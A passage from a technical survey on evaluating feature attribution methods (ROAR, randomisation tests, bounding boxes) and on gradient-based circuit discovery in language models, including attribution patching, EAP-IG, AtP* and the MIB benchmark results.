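Both kinds of curve use only the order of the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Yeh and colleagues, called infidelity, that also uses their sizes. It multiplies each feature's change by its score, adds up the products to predict the change in output, and compares this prediction with the actual change:

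infidelity = E[(I1·φ1 + … + In·φn − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φ is the list of scores, I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, and E is the average over the changes tested. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), suppose the test lowers x1, x2 or both, equally often:

| Amount subtracted | Error of integrated gradients, (0.5, 0.5) | Error of the local gradient, (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
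| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The gradient does better for the small change, and integrated gradients does better for the large one. For the large change, scores of 1/3 each would have a lower error than either method, 0.111, but would violate completeness. A tester can therefore determine which method does better by choosing the size of the change.

### Bounding boxes

Sundararajan and colleagues also compared the attributions with boxes that people had drawn around objects. They used 100 random images that met two conditions. The boxes had to cover less than two-thirds of the picture, because most of the attribution would fall inside a larger box almost automatically. Blacking out the boxes also had to reduce the class score substantially, which showed that the score depended on something inside them. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the boxes than the local gradient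 did on 82 of the 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

A larger share isn't always better, because a network can also use an object's surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network had learned that these butterflies often sit on leaves, some of the attribution belonged on the leaf. An attribution that left out the leaf would then score higher on the test but be less faithful.

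This problem remains even if the test includes only images where the boxed area is necessary for the network's output. Suppose the output is x1·x2, where x1 stands for the object and x2 for its surroundings. At (1, 1), removing the object reduces the output to 0, so the image would qualify for the test. But the surroundings are just as necessary, and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives them half the credit, which the test would count as an error.

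The test therefore measures agreement with what people consider relevant, and even an edge detector that ignores the network can do well on that.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid the off-distribution problem:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their attributions.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
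3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

The new networks have seen images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy more likely means that useful information was removed. The procedure takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to compare 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets of photographs, with five networks for each combination of settings.

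The local gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the method whose scores it averaged. The variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random. The researchers ran integrated gradients with a black baseline and 25 steps, near the low end of the usual range.

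Two later experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, also gave integrated gradients poor results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that the method did badly even though it satisfies its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by integrated gradients. Grad-CAM and the optimised masks of Fong and colleagues did best.

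These results reflect the information in the images, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose x1 and x2 are almost identical and a model uses only x1. An attribution that gives all the credit to x1 is correct, but a new model trained without x1 can use x2 and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the correct attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features. They expect testing several levels of removal to reveal it, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed.

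The same difference affects an example they used to validate the test. They generated data with 16 features,

x_i = a_i·z/10 + d_i·η + ε_i/10,

where z, η and the ε_i are random numbers, a_i and d_i are fixed, and the label is positive if z is above 0. For 12 of the features a_i is zero, so they contain no information about the label. The researchers then tested a deliberately bad ranking that put these 12 features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed them. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 had gone, and the researchers concluded that only the retrained models had exposed the bad ranking.

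However, the original linear model does use the 12 uninformative features. Every feature contains the noise η, and the model gives these 12 some weight because they help it subtract that noise from the others. The quick fall without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model relies on them, while the result with retraining was correct about the data. Which ranking is bad depends on whether the attribution should describe the model or the data.

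ROAR also gives better scores to smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, although some of the gains were small. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later version of ROAR designed to be less biased.

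They traced the effect to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, they compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing single pixels | Accuracy after removing a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle of pixels gives a far better ROAR score than removing scattered pixels, even though neither choice uses any information about the network. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps, but a rectangle can hide an entire head or wing.

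Song and colleagues also give a small example in which removing all information about the model from an attribution improves its score. In a version of it, the label equals a random bit x1, and a second random bit x2 is irrelevant. A badly trained model relies on x2, so a correct attribution ranks x2 first. Removing x2 leaves x1, so a retrained model is always right and the attribution gets the worst possible score. An attribution that ranks x1 first for every model contains no information about any of them, but it gets the best score because removing x1 reduces the retrained model's accuracy to chance.

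Integrated gradients may therefore have done poorly partly because its maps are speckled. The 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this, because smoothing another method's maps made that method perform as well as Grad-CAM and the optimised masks. A better control than random pixels would be a random map as smooth as the one under test.

### Replacing the trained weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that changes the model instead of the input. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they cannot be showing what the network has learned. A companion test compares the original network's attributions with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

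In Sarpong and Commey's summary of the results, guided backpropagation fails both tests and deconvolutional networks fail the random-weights test. The local gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients pass both, though methods can pass to different degrees. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the black background of a digit image a score of zero for any network, so even a random network's map can show the outline of the digit.

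*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* criticises the test. Its example uses digit images with noise scattered across them, where the brightness of the noise encodes the digit. Expected gradients gave similar maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for one with random weights that did no better than guessing. The test would count this as a failure, but the images were designed to make the maps of an accurate network look like those of a random one, so the article doesn't conclude that the method is unreliable.

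Sarpong and Commey say that an explanation must pass the tests, but that passing isn't sufficient. The noisy digits show that passing isn't always necessary on a particular dataset. Failure is more serious when it occurs across many ordinary images and networks. A pass rules out only that the method ignores the model, and doesn't show that the scores have the right sizes or even the right signs.

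### Systems with known answers

If researchers know which features a model uses, they can compare attributions with those features directly, as with the digits that have a patch in the corner. These digits can also expose a bad baseline, because the patch for the digit 0 is black and would get no credit with a black baseline.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text, in which Bastings and colleagues insert artificial words that reveal the label, check that the trained model uses them, and see whether each method ranks these words near the top. Such tests show whether a method can find one strong clue, but not whether it would divide credit correctly among many weak ones.

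Other tests use a formula to generate the output. According to Higgs and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark whose output is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, so each input's contribution is known. Since integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on such sums, this kind of benchmark can reveal errors in either method, but it can't show which one handles interactions better.

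The Lorenz-63 test by Higgs and colleagues (2026) includes interactions, because the equations multiply variables together. It also has separate references for sensitivity and attribution. Each reference uses a method's formula, with derivatives of the Lorenz equations in place of the network's gradients. The reference for the local gradient is the derivative, and the one for integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path.

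When a method was compared with its own type of reference, 90% to 100% of the scores agreed in sign, against 65% to 76% with the other types. The sizes of the scores separated the types much more clearly, so a test that checks only signs could miss most of the difference. A test that checks only which input has the largest score would also be weak in this system, because a random guess among the three inputs is right a third of the time.

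The test can't show whether a sensitivity or an attribution is the better explanation, because each is compared with its own reference. A mismatch can also come from the network itself. This happened in the calm regions, even though the network's forecasts were almost perfect overall (R² = 0.9999).

Higgs and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of weather models by Tian and colleagues (2026). Gradients through the neural model GraphCast overestimated the forecast's sensitivity to moisture about tenfold compared with a conventional weather model. A check showed that the gradients were numerically exact, so the error probably came from what GraphCast had learned. Without that check, the result would have looked like a failure of the gradient method.

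### Which rankings survive a change of test

Guided backpropagation fails both randomisation tests, violates the sensitivity axiom and did no better than random in ROAR. These tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence against the method.

Grad-CAM and optimised masks also do well under more than one test design. They did best in the 2021 retraining test, and their strongest points fell on the target object more often than the local gradient's did. This agreement is less convincing because both tests favour compact regions, so a blurred map can do well on both without being more informative about the network.

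Whether integrated gradients or the local gradient does better depends on the test. Integrated gradients did better on the blackout and bounding-box tests in 2016. In ROAR, neither was better than random, although *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) generally favoured methods with a baseline. The local gradient better predicted the effect of changes to some tabular data. In the Lorenz test, each method agreed best with its own reference. We would expect these reversals if the two methods answer different questions, but the tests' biases probably explain some of them too.

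Small details of a method can also reverse a result. In the ROAR test, SmoothGrad did worse than the method whose scores it averaged, but squaring the scores before averaging made it one of the best. Gains from changing the integration path often depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak agreement between popular tests of faithfulness, and that the best method on one test was often the worst on another.

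There is less evidence on how selected sets compare with the other methods. The Lorenz test included no method that selects a set, and Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared feature-selection and rule-finding methods only with one another. Carter and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews and the 2021 retraining test compared integrated gradients with selected sets, but on older networks and with tests that suited the sets. A benchmark on newer models should measure separately how well each method predicts the effect of small changes, divides a difference from a baseline among the features, and finds a sufficient set.

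### Disagreement between methods

Analysts often have to choose between conflicting explanations without any such test. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered disagreement between methods. They cared more about which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores than about the exact scores.

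The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: two of tabular data, one of news text and one of photographs. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the features identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad across all pixels was 0.001. On the news text, they also measured the share of the top 11 words that two methods placed in exactly the same position. This share was below 10% for most pairs of methods.

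The pattern was more regular on the tabular data. The local gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This fits the difference between sensitivity and contribution in the investment example.

The pattern was different for text, where all four gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than integrated gradients did with LIME or Kernel SHAP. The choice of features also matters. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images, but they scored a limited number of regions instead of individual pixels. The gradient methods might have agreed more if the researchers had summed the pixel scores over the same regions.

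Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. They can also agree because they share a baseline or another questionable assumption, so agreement doesn't prove that both are right. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features and measuring the numerical error in each. They recommend reporting a real disagreement only if none of these explains the difference.

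In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, people with machine learning experience chose between conflicting explanations of predictions about criminal defendants. In 86% of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose that every study using attributions should report ten items. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Their example for an image classifier shows how short such a report could be:

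| What to report | Example for integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| Features and display | Individual pixels |
| Baseline | Blurred image, with a blur of 30 pixels |
| Treatment of missing features | Replace them with the baseline's values |
| Path or sampling method | Straight path, 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and others |
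| Numerical error | Below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| Randomisation test | Passes with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion score of 0.74; scores change by at most 0.18 for input changes up to 0.02 |
| Known problems | Possible saturation; unusual images along the path |

The first five items would let readers see whether two conflicting attributions measure the same thing. The checklist also covers whether researchers took absolute values, smoothed the map or cut off extreme scores before displaying it. Smoothing alone can change a ROAR score, and absolute values hide whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

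Sarpong and Commey recommend evaluating a method with several tests, but their checklist requires only one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. A study could therefore satisfy the checklist by reporting only the tests that favour its method. This would be harder if the checklist required at least two tests of faithfulness, with different replacements for missing features and a random map of equal smoothness as a control.

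## Gradients and path integrals inside language models

Researchers who study how language models work want to know which parts of the network, rather than which features of the input, produced a particular answer. They face the same choice between a local gradient, a removal test and a sum of gradients along a path.

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running total for each position, and add their results to it. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces for a given text.

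### Copying an activation between two runs

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation with the one from another prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The test has four steps:

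1. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved towards "Mary".

A large change means the component carries information about who gave the bag. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference because most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold.

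One can also copy activations from the second run into the first. Suppose two heads each have an activation of 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and either one is enough to produce the full output, which is min(1, h1 + h2). Copying either head's activation from the first run into the second raises the output from 0 to 1, but copying either head's activation from the second run into the first changes nothing. Whether interchangeable components look important therefore depends on the direction of copying.

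Testing each component takes a separate forward pass, or run of the model. Testing all 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B and a 1,024-token prompt in *AtP*.

### Estimating the change from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. If a is the component's activation in the run under study, δ is the change that patching would make to it, and M is the output, then

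M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∇M(a).

This is gradient × input with the second prompt's activation as the baseline. Two forward passes give the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving in the GPT-2 XL example.

Nanda found that the estimate works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidate components, then checking them with activation patching. False negatives are worse than false positives here, because the check removes false positives, but nobody checks a component whose estimated effect is near zero.

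*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, a small part of the network that is meant to perform the task. The paper compared EAP with ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching. On two of three tasks, EAP's circuits matched the circuits people had found by hand more closely than ACDC's did.

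The individual estimates were much less accurate. On the third task, in which a small model completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The gradient can therefore overestimate effects as well as miss them.

The estimate fails completely if the output measure is the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. In the unpatched run, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient there is also zero.

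### When attention is saturated

An attention head gives each word a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two words, the weight on the first is σ(d), where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose d is 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the model's output equals this weight. Copying the activation that sets d from the second run into the first lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.5. The estimates are:

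| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.498 |
| Gradient at the first prompt | −0.015 |
| Gradient at the second prompt | −1.5 |
| Average of five gradients between them | −0.349 |

At the first prompt, the derivative is the softmax factor again, 0.998 × 0.002, so attribution patching recovers only 3% of the effect. At the second prompt, the curve is at its steepest, and the estimate is three times too large.

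Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys, the activations a head compares to get its scores. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the full −0.498. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

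AtP\* also addresses a second kind of false negative, caused by cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one.

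### Averaging gradients between two prompts

The correction for queries and keys applies only to attention. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat regions anywhere in the network by combining EAP with integrated gradients, a method they call EAP-IG. The second prompt supplies the baseline. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · [the sum over k = 1, …, m of ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))],

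where z_u and z′_u are the activations of u on the first and second prompts, z and z′ are the two prompts' word embeddings, L is the loss and ∇_v is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The model therefore runs on m blends of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. In the attention example, five gradients give an estimate that is 30% too small, and 30 would bring the error down to about 5%. But the method mainly has to rank the edges, which may need less precision.

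"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compared EAP-IG with EAP on six simple language tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. Each test kept the highest-scoring edges, replaced all other activations with those from the second prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better on every task. On matching a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP.

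EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true patching effects than EAP's did, and it was better at identifying the 50 or so most important edges. But it did not consistently estimate the size of the effects more accurately. On the task with John and Mary, circuits from both gradient methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, compared with more than 80% for circuits from activation patching.

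In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) blend the internal activations instead of the prompts. If only one component moves from its first value to its second, completeness means that, with enough steps, its score equals the activation-patching effect. Blending the prompts doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a component computes h = x², and the output is h². Blending h gives it a score of 1, the full change in output. Blending x makes h equal α², so the derivative of the output with respect to h is 2α², which averages 2/3, and h scores 2/3. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software library for finding circuits, describes EAP-IG as satisfying completeness, but this is true only for the input embeddings, not for components inside the network.

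Marks and colleagues score units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call these directions features, though they are not features of the input. In Pythia-70M, ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most of these units but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. *RelP* (2025) reports similar weaknesses in attribution patching on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M.

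Another experiment tested whether the scores were useful. A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. People then examined the internal features with the largest effects and removed those related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% overall, and from 24.4% to 76.0% for the group with the lowest accuracy. This is good evidence that the scores identified features the classifier used, but the experiment did not compare integrated gradients with other ways of finding them.

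### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test for such methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks: choosing the right name, as in the example with John and Mary; adding and subtracting; answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours; and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

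For a circuit C, let m(C) be the logit difference when everything outside the circuit takes its activation from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network and ∅ is a circuit with nothing in it. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network. MIB computes f for circuits of many sizes and summarises the curve in two ways. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f itself, so higher is better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give both scores on hidden test data:

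| Task and model | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG, prompts | CMD: EAP-IG, activations | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Names, Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Names, Gemma 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
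| Colours, Qwen 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Colours, Gemma 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Science (easy), Gemma 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Science (easy), Llama 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Science (hard), Llama 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts performs best on average. Its CPR is higher than plain EAP's in all 11 rows. But leaving out components that work against the right answer also raises a circuit's CPR. Gemma's score of 3.20 means that its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, so they are effective but don't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour.

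Averaging gradients doesn't reliably produce more faithful circuits. By CMD, which measures faithfulness, blending the prompts is better than plain EAP in four rows, equal in four and worse in three. Its average is slightly better, but without the row for names with Qwen 2.5, plain EAP would be ahead. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EAP scored 0.73 at identifying the circuit's edges, EAP-IG with blended prompts 0.71 and EAP-IG with blended activations 0.81.

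Exact activation patching of every edge did even worse in some cases, with a CMD of 0.49 for names with Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it could only be run on fewer examples, or because patching one edge at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many. Integrated gradients can give credit to interchangeable heads that single patches miss, which could help EAP-IG here.

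Arad and colleagues report the results of a competition on the benchmark later in 2025. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a pruning method, which raised CPR for names from 1.85 to 2.43 with GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 with Qwen 2.5. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This method usually matched or improved on EAP-IG, but its CMD for colours with Llama 3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

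### Corrections from 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to the estimate:

δ · ∇M(a) + ½ · δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. A program can compute this term for one component with a second backward pass.

In the attention example, the corrected estimate is −0.059, only 12% of the true effect, because the second derivative is also close to zero on a plateau. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the change into several steps and applies the correction at each. With five steps, the estimate is −0.488, but the trapezoidal rule gives −0.497 in this example without second derivatives.

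Their tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size, so they compared the two methods only on smaller ones. Their method's error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of integrated gradients in the hardest setting, for the same amount of computation.

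They also suggest that saturation at the component itself may not explain most of the error. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. *Beyond Patching* (2026), by contrast, attributes EAP's failures to places where the loss is flat. The two explanations are compatible, because saturation in a later layer can make the loss flat with respect to an earlier component.

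An approach that takes less computation is to measure the error on a few components and use it to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a sample of neurons, find the median error of the estimates for that sample, and add it to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. The correction works when most errors have the same sign.

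Other researchers have changed the path. The EAP-GP experiments on GPT-2 showed flat regions at both ends of a straight path. EAP-GP's own path starts at the first prompt's embeddings. According to *CircuitKIT*, each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the second prompt. IG² does much the same for images, and both methods have the drawback that the path depends on the model being explained.

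### A path that does not depend on the coordinates

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different argument for the straight path in attribution between two layers. A pixel or a table column is a natural unit, but a hidden layer's activation is a list of numbers that could be described equally well in rotated coordinates. Apollo Research argues that nothing important about the computation should depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate them so that the activation lies along one axis, that axis should get all the credit, because the values on the others are zero.

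For example, take a layer with two units, a baseline of (0, 0) and an activation of (1, 1). Apart from a change of scale, describing the layer by the sum s = x1 + x2 and the difference d = x1 − x2 is a rotation. The difference is zero at both ends. Suppose the next layer computes s·d²:

| Path | Score of s | Score of d |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

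On the straight path, d stays at zero. The other two paths leave the diagonal and return to it, which gives d a score even though it is zero at the start and the end. Averaging them, as the Shapley value does, doesn't fix this. Apollo Research combines this requirement with Friedman's theorem and concludes that only the straight path remains. The original symmetry theorem compared only single-path methods.

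The argument requires the path to stay the same when the coordinates change. Recalculating Shapley values for s and d would give both a score of zero, because d has no distance to move, but the path would then depend on the coordinates. The argument is also weaker for a layer of ReLU neurons, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the layer natural coordinates.

Apollo Research leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero and the average activation can both be inconsistent between layers. For example, if a unit is −1 or 1 equally often and feeds into a ReLU, its average is 0, and the ReLU of 0 is 0. But the ReLU's average output is 0.5, so the scores don't add up to the difference from the second layer's baseline. Using activations from a second prompt as the baseline avoids this, because one run of the model gives matching baselines for every layer. Cui and Fan's black image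 gives matching baselines for image models in the same way.

One commenter on the post rejected completeness as a requirement and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Another asked whether ablation would be faster. It is faster for a single pair of units, since it takes one forward pass. But separately testing every pair between two layers of 768 units takes 589,824 passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 38,400 forward and backward passes.

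### Costs, blended inputs and the choice of prompts

Blending the prompts in five steps multiplies the gradient computation by about five. Blending activations also multiplies it by the number of layers, because each layer needs separate gradient calculations. With 32 layers, that is about 160 gradient calculations for each pair of prompts.

The path also passes through states that the model never produces. The point halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" usually doesn't correspond to any word. One argument for patching from a real prompt is that every component takes a value it has in some actual run, but the intermediate steps of EAP-IG lack this advantage. Even ordinary patching can create unusual combinations, because one component's activation comes from a different prompt than the rest.

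All of these methods depend on the pair of prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, δ is zero, and so is its score. As Nanda points out, the prompts about John and Mary therefore can't be used to find out how the model recognises that the next word should be a name. Replacing a name with a random third one would change the task, because the model would then only have to prefer the right name to an unrelated one. MIB therefore fixes the second prompt for every example. Where Marks and colleagues had no natural second prompt, as in the experiment on professions, they measured the effect of setting each activation to zero, which brings back the problem of deciding what a zero activation means.
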